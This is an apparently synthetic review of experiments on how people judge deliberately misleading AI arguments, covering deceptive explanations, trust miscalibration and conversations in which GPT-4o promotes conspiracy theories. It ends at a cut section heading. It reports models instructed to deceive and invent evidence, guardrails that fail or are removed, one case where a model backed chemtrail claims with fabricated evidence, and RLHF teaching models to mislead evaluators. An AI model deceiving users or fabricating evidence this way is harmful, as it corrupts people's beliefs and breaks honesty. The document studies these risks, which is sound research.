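# Deliberately misleading AI arguments as tests of human judgment and its safeguards

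## What these experiments test and how to read them

A planted deception is a false or misleading argument that experimenters deliberately show participants, knowing the right answer themselves. Psychologists and computer scientists use planted deceptions to study how well people judge the arguments of large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. In some experiments, participants read a short justification for a wrong answer. In others, they chat with an assistant instructed to mislead them, take its advice over several rounds, or hear two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. Many experiments also test a safeguard, which here means any measure meant to help people reject bad AI arguments without rejecting good ones, such as a warning, a checking tool, feedback on earlier answers, or an opposing debater.

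These experiments address questions from two research fields. Misinformation researchers want to know how fluent machine-written falsehoods affect people's beliefs. Researchers in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, want to know whether a human judge can still reach the right answer when the system supplying the arguments may be wrong or dishonest.

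### Why researchers plant deceptions

Everyday use of AI gives poor evidence on either matter, because errors are scattered among correct answers and users often fail to recognise them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people most often consult language models about things they do not already know, so they are badly placed to catch mistakes. The effects of bad dietary or financial advice may take a long time to appear. A failed job application has many possible causes besides the chatbot that polished it, and some historical or personal questions never get a settled answer. So when a company adds a warning to its assistant and users carry on as before, nobody can tell whether the warning failed or the assistant was making few errors anyway.

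When researchers plant the deception themselves, they know in every case whether agreeing with the AI was a mistake. They pick questions with settled answers, decide which arguments will be false, and score each judgment against an answer key. The key must be established independently of the system under test. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study of AI advice on used-car prices, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had three automotive experts set the key without seeing the AI's verdicts. Jones and colleagues wrote 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Students in a trial run averaged 47%, about what guessing would give, which left room for an adviser to move people toward right or wrong answers.

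### The full design

Each participant first answers a question alone and states how confident they are. The experimenters then randomly assign the participant an AI argument for either the right answer (the honest control) or the wrong one (the deceptive argument). They also randomly assign whether the participant gets the safeguard, so there are four conditions. The participant then answers the same question again, and the experimenters compare both answers with the answer key. In a debriefing afterward, they tell participants what the AI was instructed to do and which answers were correct.

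Studies often omit a condition, and each omission limits the results differently. Without the honest control, researchers cannot distinguish people who detect falsehoods from people who disbelieve everything. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to a common design in which respondents rate only false headlines, because a person may do well simply by distrusting all news. Without the no-safeguard condition, researchers may credit the safeguard for resistance that is due to easy questions or feeble arguments. Without the deceptive arguments, a study can measure the safeguard's drawbacks but not how much deception it prevents.

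Jones and colleagues had this problem in their third experiment. To keep enough people in each of its eight groups, they had the adviser argue for the wrong answer on every participant's last question, so they could not compare true with false arguments there. They restored the comparison in their fourth experiment.

The judgment before the advice is easier to leave out, since random assignment keeps the groups comparable, but without it researchers can't tell whether someone who ends up wrong after a deceptive argument was wrong all along. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of people taking AI advice, 20 of which asked for a judgment both before and after the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The four in which the advice contradicts the first answer are the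 most informative, because when the two agree, the final answer shows little about whether the person relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls keeping a right answer against wrong advice correct self-reliance and giving it up over-reliance. It calls dropping a wrong answer for right advice correct AI reliance and keeping the wrong answer incorrect self-reliance.

### What the outcomes measure

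Accuracy is the share of final answers that match the answer key. Belief change is how far a participant moves towards the AI's position between the two judgments, usually on a confidence scale. Acceptance of wrong answers is the share of deceptive arguments after which the participant endorses the false answer. Reported trust is what participants say on a questionnaire about how reliable, likeable or honest the AI seemed.

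Two more measures compare the acceptance rates of honest and deceptive arguments. Discernment is the first rate minus the second, and it describes the people judging. The truth advantage is how much more persuasive arguments for true claims are than equally motivated arguments for false ones, and it describes the arguments.

These measures can give very different results. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last conversation was about a question the participant had felt unsure of. The adviser always argued against the participant's first answer, and was right about half the time. After the conversation, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Researchers who recorded only belief change would have found a powerful effect and missed that people were no better informed.

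Reported trust also does not always match behaviour. When the same researchers withheld feedback, participants whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row rated it as more often incorrect than did participants whose adviser had always been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet they followed its advice on the last question almost as often (89% against 90%). Raees and Papangelis likewise conclude from their review that ratings of trust or confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI when they should.

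Acceptance rates need a baseline because people who are close to guessing will often change their answers whatever anyone tells them. Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of such a switch as (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was about 40% for the uncertain questions in their first experiment. An acceptance rate of 60% is therefore much weaker evidence of persuasion on those questions than on a question the participant felt sure about, where the baseline is close to zero.

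### When a safeguard produces only distrust

The hypothetical figures in this table show why the honest control is needed. They assume two-option questions, so accepting an honest argument or rejecting a deceptive one gives the correct answer.

| | No safeguard | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Accept honest arguments | 80% | 60% |
| Accept deceptive arguments | 60% | 40% |
| Discernment | 20 points | 20 points |
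| Accuracy if all arguments are deceptive | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy if half are deceptive | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy if one in ten is deceptive | 76% | 60% |

In a study that planted only deceptive arguments, the safeguard would look like a clear success, raising accuracy from 40% to 60%. With an even mix of honest and deceptive arguments, the gain would disappear. If only a tenth of the arguments were deceptive, the safeguard would lower accuracy by 16 points. Participants would have become more suspicious of every argument without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

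The general rule is short. Let d be the share of arguments that are deceptive, H the acceptance rate for honest arguments and F the rate for deceptive ones. Then

accuracy = (1 − d) × H + d × (1 − F).

A safeguard that lowers H and F by the same amount raises overall accuracy when d is above one half and lowers it when d is below. Experimenters choose d for statistical convenience, often setting it at one half, but it may be far lower in ordinary use. If so, overall accuracy in the laboratory is a poor guide to the safeguard's effect elsewhere. The two acceptance rates, H and F, carry over better, provided people do not adjust their suspicion to the amount of deception they expect. They may well make that adjustment.

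Signal detection theory, a framework from sensory psychology, formalises the separation. As *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* explains, it distinguishes between the ability to tell true from false and a general tendency to call things true or false. Its usual index of ability converts each acceptance rate to a position on the normal curve, then subtracts one position from the other. The illustrative safeguard does slightly worse than no safeguard on this index, which falls from about 0.59 to 0.51.

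Something similar happens with real safeguards against misinformation. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checking, media-literacy tips and similar measures on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found both effects named in the title. General suspicion may be especially unhelpful to such readers. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 papers and found that people already err slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news.

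The experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows the opposite case, with an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict on a car's price. A second group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, but this gain came from following the AI more often rather than from better judgment. The second group accepted correct advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). If half the advice had been wrong, the same rates would have given an accuracy of 55.8% in the first group and 56.4% in the second.

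Other results are harder to interpret. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) also used an AI that was right on three questions in four. Half the participants saw its arguments for both possible answers before a free conversation with it. They moved less towards the AI's own answer, which suggests that they trusted it less. But they were also more accurate where the AI was wrong, with no matching loss where it was right, which suggests that they were better at judging when to trust it. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and the gain on the AI's errors came from an exploratory analysis, so the experiment does not settle which interpretation is right.

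Scoring by accuracy also counts every mistake as equally bad, which is a choice. Guay and colleagues ask researchers to state in advance how they weigh believing something false against rejecting something true. A hospital that fears one disastrous recommendation more than ten unnecessary second opinions might reasonably want a safeguard that makes its staff suspicious of everything, but it should know that the safeguard has this effect.

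### Errors, instructed deception and unprompted deception

The wrong arguments shown to participants come from different sources. A planted error is a mistake that the AI system made while trying to do the task, and that experimenters then selected for the study. Mishra and colleagues asked a model for its actual opinion of each car's price, without telling it to mislead, and picked three correct assessments for every incorrect one.

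Instructed deception is deception a model produces because the experimenter told it to. Jones and colleagues told their model to persuade the participant of an assigned answer as effectively as possible and explicitly allowed it to make things up. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) likewise asked for the misleading explanations they showed participants in *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs*.

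Unprompted deception is misleading output that a model produces without being told to mislead, whether or not it intends to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between prompted and unprompted deception, which they call "intended" and "unintended sophistry". They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard training method that rewards a model for answers people approve of, and found that it raised human approval of the model's answers but barely made them more correct.

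The two kinds of deception are not always clearly distinct. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of a model the same hidden goal. They told one to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's responses contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% of the second's. The experimenters supplied the motive in both cases, but the second version used manipulative tactics without being asked to.

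A safeguard that works on errors may fail on deception. Recchia and colleagues looked at cases where participants answered correctly although the AI had initially been wrong, and found that many had caught the AI contradicting itself. They warn that a competent deceiver would leave fewer contradictions to find. People are also poor at telling error from deception. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser argued for the wrong answer on four questions in a row, and participants saw the correct answer each time. Participants still rated honest error and deliberate instruction as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale).

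### Debate and consultancy

Much of the work on scalable oversight uses two further procedures in which a judge, either a person or a weaker model, hears arguments and decides which answer is right. In a debate, two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers. When only one answer is correct, one side has to defend a falsehood, and the honest opponent acts as the safeguard. Debate depends on the correct answer being easier to defend convincingly, so experiments measure how often the judge chooses it.

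In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees will score 50%. Recchia and colleagues object that this removes the temptation they consider most realistic, which is to defer to a system because it is known to be right most of the time.

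## Written explanations that argue for the wrong answer

The simplest way to plant a deception is to give participants a short text that they read once and cannot question. Any effect must come from the text's wording and from participants' belief that an AI system produced it.

Computer scientists were studying misleading explanations before language models could write fluent ones. An explanation then usually meant an account of how a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, had reached its verdict, such as a list of the words that counted most. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) credits Lakkaraju and Bastani with showing in 2020 that someone can craft such accounts to mislead even experts. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2022) altered the explanations that an existing tool gave for text classifiers and studied how to detect the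 alterations. Those explanations misrepresented how the program had reached its verdict, though the verdict itself could be right. In more recent experiments, deceptive explanations are AI-written justifications for calling a true statement false or a false statement true, and they need not have anything to do with how the model works.

### How Danry and colleagues made the explanations

Danry and colleagues started with 40 news headlines, some true and some false. They used GPT-3, a language model now old enough to make the test less realistic, and showed it twelve sample explanations from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. Then they gave it each headline and had it complete the sentences "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because". GPT-3 completed both whether the headline was true or false, which gave the researchers five honest and five deceptive explanations for each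 headline.

The authors ranked GPT-3's texts by how closely each one matched its headline in meaning and how little it repeated itself. A professional fact-checker had taught them standard procedure, and each author independently checked the truth and logic of the best-ranked texts. After further exclusions they had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ detectably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. Because of the filtering, participants never saw GPT-3's incoherent texts. The authors defend this on the ground that a propagandist would filter too.

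One true headline reported that the Florida House had passed a bill creating an election police force. The honest explanation mentioned the new office the bill set up, while the deceptive one denied that the House had passed or even considered the bill.

The participants were 589 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each rated 20 headlines on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), saw the AI's feedback, and could then revise the rating. The slider stayed at the first rating unless they moved it. For 289 participants the feedback was only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the other 300 also saw an explanation. About half the feedback in each group was wrong, and the accurate half served as an honest control. Comparing the two groups separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of a label alone, but the experiment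 did not test a safeguard.

### What an explanation adds to a wrong label

The main regression yields the following average ratings after feedback.

| | Right label only | Right label and explanation | Wrong label only | Wrong label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |

The wrong label accounts for most of the effect. People rated true headlines a point lower when told, with no reason given, that they were false than when told they were true. Adding a deceptive explanation lowered those ratings by another quarter of a point and raised belief in false headlines by a quarter of a point. As a result, people who read the deceptive explanations rated false headlines above true ones, while those who saw only wrong labels still rated true headlines slightly higher.

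In Danry and colleagues' study, a wrong label produced a drop of 1.01 for true headlines, and the explanation produced a further drop of 0.25. The coefficients reported for true headlines, −1.72 and −0.72, could be mistaken for these drops, but they are interaction terms, which measure how far an effect on true headlines differs from the same effect on false ones.

Honest explanations helped readers, widening the gap between true and false headlines by 0.22 points, but deceptive explanations reduced it by 0.50. On these figures, adding explanations to an AI's labels would help readers on balance only if fewer than about three in ten labels were wrong, assuming that readers respond the same way however many errors they expect.

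The result may not extend far beyond news. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint of the same experiment, also describes 610 people who rated trivia statements, such as whether the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators. Wrong labels without explanations had an even larger effect there, leaving average belief at 3.48 for false statements and 2.43 for true ones. Adding deceptive explanations had no detectable further effect. The researchers suggest that people care less about trivia and so need no reasons to change their minds. Alternatively, participants may have known too little to resist even a label without an explanation, so an argument could add little.

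The trivia group also accounts for the different totals in the two papers. The preprint reports 1,192 participants and 23,840 ratings, and the 2025 paper reports 589 and 11,780. The headline data and the regression results are the same in both, so the 2025 paper is not a replication. One passage in its methods section still gives 23,840 ratings alongside 589 participants.

### Whether the false arguments were more persuasive

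The finding in the paper's title comes from a different comparison. Danry and colleagues took the absolute difference between each participant's first and second rating. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, both on true headlines (0.94 points against 0.54) and on false headlines (0.68 against 0.39). The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, meaning they had not publicly committed to it before collecting the data.

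Measuring persuasion by absolute change can distort comparisons because the rating scale has limits. Suppose a reader rates a true headline 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. An honest explanation can raise that rating by at most 1, while a deceptive one can lower it by as much as 3. If each explanation moves the reader half the available distance, the changes are 0.5 and 1.5. The deceptive explanation then looks three times as persuasive, although the two worked equally well.

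The same reasoning holds for any starting rating s. If both arguments cover a share k of the available distance, then on a true headline

honest change = k × (5 − s) and deceptive change = k × (s − 1).

The deceptive argument scores higher on this measure whenever the reader already leaned towards the truth, which means s is above 3 for a true headline or below 3 for a false one. If readers are better than chance at judging news, deceptive arguments will therefore look more persuasive than honest ones, even when they aren't.

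A control for the starting rating would deal with this, but the paper has none. In the appendix, the regression behind the comparison has a single predictor, whether the feedback was honest or deceptive. (The table's two columns carry the headings "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items", but its note and its numbers match false and true headlines.)

The published averages allow a rough correction. Final ratings of false headlines averaged 1.61 among readers of honest explanations, after an average change of 0.39, and 2.64 among readers of deceptive ones, after an average change of 0.68. If nearly everyone who changed their rating moved towards the AI's label, both groups' ratings started at about 2.0. For true headlines, the same arithmetic gives starting ratings of 3.2 and 3.3. The close agreement suggests the assumption is about right.

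| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated starting rating | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Change after honest explanation | 0.39 of a possible 1.0 (39%) | 0.54 of a possible 1.7 (32%) |
| Change after deceptive explanation | 0.68 of a possible 3.0 (23%) | 0.94 of a possible 2.3 (41%) |

Measured this way, the finding reverses for false headlines, where honest explanations achieved a larger share of their maximum possible effect than deceptive ones did. For true headlines, deceptive explanations still have an advantage, but it is only about half of the original 0.40. Across all headlines, each kind of explanation achieved about a third of its maximum possible effect.

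The people who saw only labels provide another check. A bare label contains no argument, so if wrong labels also moved people further than right ones, the quality of the arguments cannot be the reason. Assuming this group had the same starting ratings, as random assignment should have ensured, wrong labels moved them further than right ones by roughly 0.1 on false headlines and by 0.3 to 0.4 on true ones. Most of the gap on true headlines therefore appeared even without explanations.

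The deceptive explanations still moved beliefs a long way, and someone worried about propaganda may care most about that. But the experiment does not show that false arguments persuade better than true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may have made the deceptive explanations more convincing, as they do for false news, but the rating scale may account for most of the difference. They published their raw data, so anyone could rerun the comparison with the first rating as a control. A future study could also use claims about which people are undecided, as in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), whose participants start near the midpoint.

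The same research group had earlier drawn the more cautious conclusion in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022). Their experiment with 128 people varied whether the explanations were honest and whether they seemed to come from human fact-checkers or an AI system. The rough correction above fits that title better than it fits the later paper's title.

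### Logical validity

The researchers also asked whether people could recognize the deceptive explanations by their bad logic. They called an explanation logically valid if the label would have to be true whenever the explanation was true. The denial that the Florida House had passed the bill is valid because, if it were accurate, the headline would have to be false. Another deceptive explanation supported a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza" by describing a bus tour with a different name. This explanation is invalid because the headline would not follow even if the tour were real.

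Participants believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid (coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). Validity made no detectable difference for true headlines. Danry and colleagues conclude that some participants noticed the gap in the reasoning, and they recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments.

The evidence for this is limited. There were only eleven false headlines, four with valid deceptive explanations and seven with invalid ones. Each headline had one deceptive explanation, so nobody can compare a valid and an invalid argument for the same claim. The seven with invalid arguments included reports that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay and that the Biden administration had begged Donald Trump for the nuclear codes. Readers may have resisted those stories because they were outlandish rather than because the explanations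 were invalid.

The regression is also inconsistent with the average ratings. Its coefficients imply averages of 2.58 after valid deceptive explanations of false headlines and 2.35 after invalid ones, but the average for both groups combined was 2.64, and a combined average cannot be higher than both of its parts. The text describes the analysis as limited to people who read explanations, but the appendix table lists 11,780 ratings, which is the whole sample. The analysis therefore seems to include people who saw only labels and had no logic to assess.

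A second analysis in the 2024 preprint gives some further support to the idea that apparent relevance matters when the claim is false. The researchers had GPT-4, a later model, estimate on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the general public would think each deceptive explanation supported its label. Higher estimates went with larger increases in belief in false headlines, but this relationship almost disappeared for true headlines. The evidence is limited because it comes from the same few explanations and relies on a model's guess about human readers.

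The authors coded 14 of the 28 honest control explanations as logically invalid. On true headlines, 9 of the 17 honest explanations were invalid, compared with 7 of the 17 deceptive ones. The honest explanation for a 2022 headline about President Biden's approval ratings called him the vice president. GPT-3's arguments for the truth were not strong, which may partly explain why deceptive explanations keep their advantage on true headlines.

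### Reflection, trust and knowledge

Danry and colleagues looked for traits that might protect people from wrong feedback. After the headlines, participants answered three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer. High scorers had been better at recognising false news in earlier research, but here the scores had no significant relationship with how much wrong feedback swayed people, with or without explanations. However, three questions give only a coarse measure, so the study could easily have missed a modest protective effect.

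For each additional standard deviation of trust in the AI system, a wrong label pulled ratings about 0.35 points further on false headlines and 0.23 points further on true ones. Trust did not increase the effect of explanations beyond that. But participants answered the trust questionnaire at the end, so some may have reported more trust because they had gone along with the AI.

After rating a headline, participants also rated how much they knew about its topic. The authors found that self-rated knowledge interacted with deceptive explanations of false headlines (0.18, p = 0.02), and they suggest that people who think themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible. When all the relevant coefficients are added up, however, people who felt well informed were still slightly less credulous than others, though deceptive explanations removed most of that advantage. When a false headline came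 with only a wrong label, each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge went with a rating about 0.16 points lower. With a deceptive explanation as well, the difference shrank to 0.05. Because participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, a confident explanation may also have made them feel better informed.

### Equal trust in right and wrong answers

Fan and colleagues measured trust rather than belief. They recruited 205 people from a US university and from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions used to test language models. The experimenters assigned the AI the right answer on 10 questions and a wrong answer on 30, and Llama 3.3, an openly available model, wrote a short explanation supporting each assigned answer. Participants then rated their trust in the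 explanation from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

The experimenters varied the explanations along four dimensions: the form of the reasoning, the kind of evidence, the tone and the visual presentation. Explanations that resembled sober expert writing preserved trust best, while flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse than a neutral tone. The experimenters also ranked 126 combinations of features, but they had fewer than 6,000 ratings of wrong answers, or about 45 per combination. With so few ratings each, some combinations will rank near the top by luck, so the broad pattern deserves more weight than the ranking.

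Their central measure is the trust miscalibration gap, the average trust in explanations of wrong answers minus the average trust in explanations of right ones. A gap of zero means people trust both equally. A negative gap means they trust explanations of right answers more, as they should.

Fan and colleagues report almost no gap in trust, with averages of 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones on a seven-point scale. These averages cover only the roughly 65% of ratings for which participants gave the explanation itself as their main reason. When participants cited their own knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all ratings, trust was about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers, so people could somewhat tell the difference, but the gap was small.

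Restricting the comparison to people who credited the explanation makes equality more likely. Participants chose their reason after seeing the answer, so someone who recognised a mistake would tend to cite their own knowledge, which would remove their rating from the main comparison. The remaining ratings come largely from cases in which people had only the explanation to go on. The result is still worrying for those cases, because a fluent paragraph gave readers almost no clue to whether the answer was right.

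Near-equal trust in honest and deceptive explanations suggests that people cannot tell the two apart, but not that the deceptive ones are better at changing minds. Measuring persuasion requires either asking readers for their judgment before they see the argument or including a comparison group that reads no argument, and Fan and colleagues did neither. Their participants could have rated both kinds of explanation a lukewarm 4.5 without changing their opinions. A reader who starts out sure of the truth could also move far toward the wrong answer after a deceptive explanation and still trust it less than an honest one.

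Asking people to accept or reject an answer measures something closer to what they would actually do. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. One group saw only the answers, while another also saw a second model's written defence of each answer.

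Palod and colleagues conclude that such one-sided explanations raise acceptance whether the answer is right or wrong. However, their accuracy and recall scores imply that acceptance rose from 61% to 75% for right answers and only from about 53% to 58% for wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so chance could easily produce a five-point rise. False trust, their measure of the share of accepted answers that were wrong, fell slightly, from 47% to 44%. The explanations seem to have helped right answers more than wrong ones, but the study is too small to establish this.

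### Which questions and readers were most vulnerable

The average gap in the experiment by Fan and colleagues conceals large differences between questions.

| Questions | Trust when the answer was right | Trust when it was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.98 | 3.69 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.88 | 4.79 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.53 | 4.73 | +0.20 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 | −1.29 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 | −1.12 |
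| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 | −1.03 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.76 | 4.68 | −0.08 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 | +0.51 |

On easy questions, people trusted explanations of wrong answers far less than explanations of right ones. On hard questions, they trusted explanations of wrong answers slightly more. The authors attribute this to falling self-confidence, which makes people defer to the AI. But deference alone would lead people to trust both kinds of explanation equally, so it does not explain why they trusted the wrong ones more. Perhaps some questions are hard because a wrong option looks more natural than the right one, which makes it easier to argue for convincingly.

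Fan and colleagues explain the differences between subjects by saying that fact-driven fields allow arguments to use authoritative-sounding evidence, while people scrutinise arguments more in fields that depend on logic or interpretation. Politics and history don't fit this explanation well, since many exam questions in those subjects are about facts. The differences may depend more on what participants already knew. People without medical training can seldom check a claim about physiology, but many can recognise a wrong statement about a war or an election.

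Participants aged 18 to 24 distinguished least between right and wrong answers, with a gap of −0.14. The gap was around −0.5 or −0.6 in the age groups between 25 and 64. The oldest group had the largest gap, −1.07, but contained only five people. The gap was also smaller for people without a bachelor's degree (about −0.2) than for those with one (−0.56). The age and education patterns may largely reflect the same people. The youngest group made up 84 of the 205 participants, and many of them were probably students who had not yet graduated, since the researchers recruited partly at a university.

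Fan and colleagues also list people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable. Participants who strongly trusted AI rated wrong answers 4.61 on average, compared with 3.65 among those who strongly distrusted it. But they rated right answers 5.78, so their gap (wrong minus right) of −1.17 was the widest of any trust group. People who strongly distrusted AI rated right and wrong answers almost the same, at 3.60 and 3.65. They were harder to mislead but no better at telling a sound explanation from an unsound one. Each of these two groups had only about five people.

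Trust also declined a little over the session, from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end. The researchers link this to participants repeatedly detecting wrong answers, because trust was lower after long runs of "detected" attacks. But they counted an attack as detected whenever a participant scored it 3 or less, so the participants with long runs are those who give low scores in general. Their next score would probably be low whether or not they had detected anything.

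## Conversations with an AI told to promote a false belief

People can object to an AI's argument in a conversation and the model can respond, which a written explanation doesn't allow. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared how much the two formats changed opinions on British political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

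Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so that result doesn't show whether conversation is as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question with 3,996 American adults. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for the theory, which the paper calls "bunking", or against it.

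### Why participants started out unsure

Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and described their reasons for believing and doubting it. A model condensed the description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to the conversation, which lasted about five minutes in the first three studies and about ten in the fourth. They typically sent four or five messages and then rated the same sentence again.

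Participants started near the midpoint of the belief scale, so the model had about as much room to raise belief as to lower it. This avoids the scale problem in Danry and colleagues' comparison, although the average starting belief in Study 1 was about 55, which left slightly more room for debunking. Everyone came from the same pool, and chance decided whether the model promoted or debunked the belief. If the researchers had tested promotion on sceptics and debunking on believers, any difference might have come from the kind of person in each group.

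Since participants chose their own conspiracy theories, the researchers could not determine in advance which were true. An automated fact check afterwards classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The experiments had no control group that discussed another topic, because earlier studies had found that such conversations leave conspiracy beliefs almost unchanged.

### Promotion worked as well as debunking

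Study 1, with 1,092 participants, used a version of GPT-4o that the safety research organisation FAR.AI had retrained so that it almost never refused a request. When promoting the false belief, the model was instructed to make the most compelling case it could, argue like a confident expert and invent evidence if that helped. The debunking instructions also allowed it to invent evidence, so the honest control sometimes supported its true conclusion with false evidence.

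Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two changes was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from about 1 point in favour of debunking to 4 points in favour of promotion. Among people who are unsure, arguing for the truth therefore probably shifts average belief little more, if at all, than arguing against it, although Jones and colleagues did find an advantage for the truth when models argued about quiz questions.

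Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of conversations where the model argued against the theory and 7% of those where it argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in these larger shifts. However, some of the gap may come from the limits of the scale. People who start above 60 cannot rise by 40 points, and people who start below 40 cannot fall by 40. The average starting belief was 55, so more people probably started above 60 than below 40. Comparing only people who started between 40 and 60 would remove the effect of these limits.

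Participants also liked the promoting model better. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale) and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 on a ten-point scale). Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, slightly more after those with the promoting model. The researchers note that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their views while the promoting model could agree with them.

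One sentence in the paper, on the pooled results of all four studies, contradicts this pattern: in it, the debunking model has the higher ratings. The reported advantage for trust, 0.09 standard deviations, matches the advantage that promotion had in each of the first two studies, so the sentence probably reverses the two conditions.

### Standard guardrails

Guardrails are the training and filters that a developer adds to keep a model from producing harmful output. Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 people, using the ordinary GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to customers. The guardrails made no detectable difference. The ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the retrained one. Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points after the model promoted it and fell by 12.9 points after the model debunked it.

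One participant in this study was unsure whether the government was spreading "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o endorsed the theory and backed it with fabricated evidence. The participant's confidence in the theory rose from 49 to 99, and by the end of the conversation they were calling for people to stand up to those in power.

Developers control guardrails, which in principle apply to everyone who uses a model through the developer's own service. Someone who can retrain the model can remove them, as FAR.AI did for Study 1. A propagandist using GPT-4o would not have needed to retrain it, since a written instruction was enough to make it promote a false belief.

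### How the researchers checked the models' claims

Costello and colleagues built an automated system to measure how much the models relied on false claims. A small model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family split each reply into factual claims, picked out those concrete enough to check, and marked which ones supported the side the replying model had been assigned. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web, then scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). The researchers counted any claim that scored below 40 as false. The system checked 95,707 claims in the first three studies. A typical conversation contained about 35, of which 12 or 13 were concrete claims that bore on the theory.

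| | Belief change after promotion | Belief change after debunking | False claims in promotion | False claims in debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: GPT-4o with safety training removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Study 2: ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Study 3: ordinary GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Sonar's scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers in earlier work, but it may be less reliable on the obscure details in many conspiracy theories. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than any single percentage, provided that Sonar does not score a claim lower simply because it favours a conspiracy theory.

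Even when allowed to invent evidence, GPT-4o made false claims only about a quarter of the time. Most of what it said to support false theories was accurate or at least not clearly wrong.

### An instruction to be accurate

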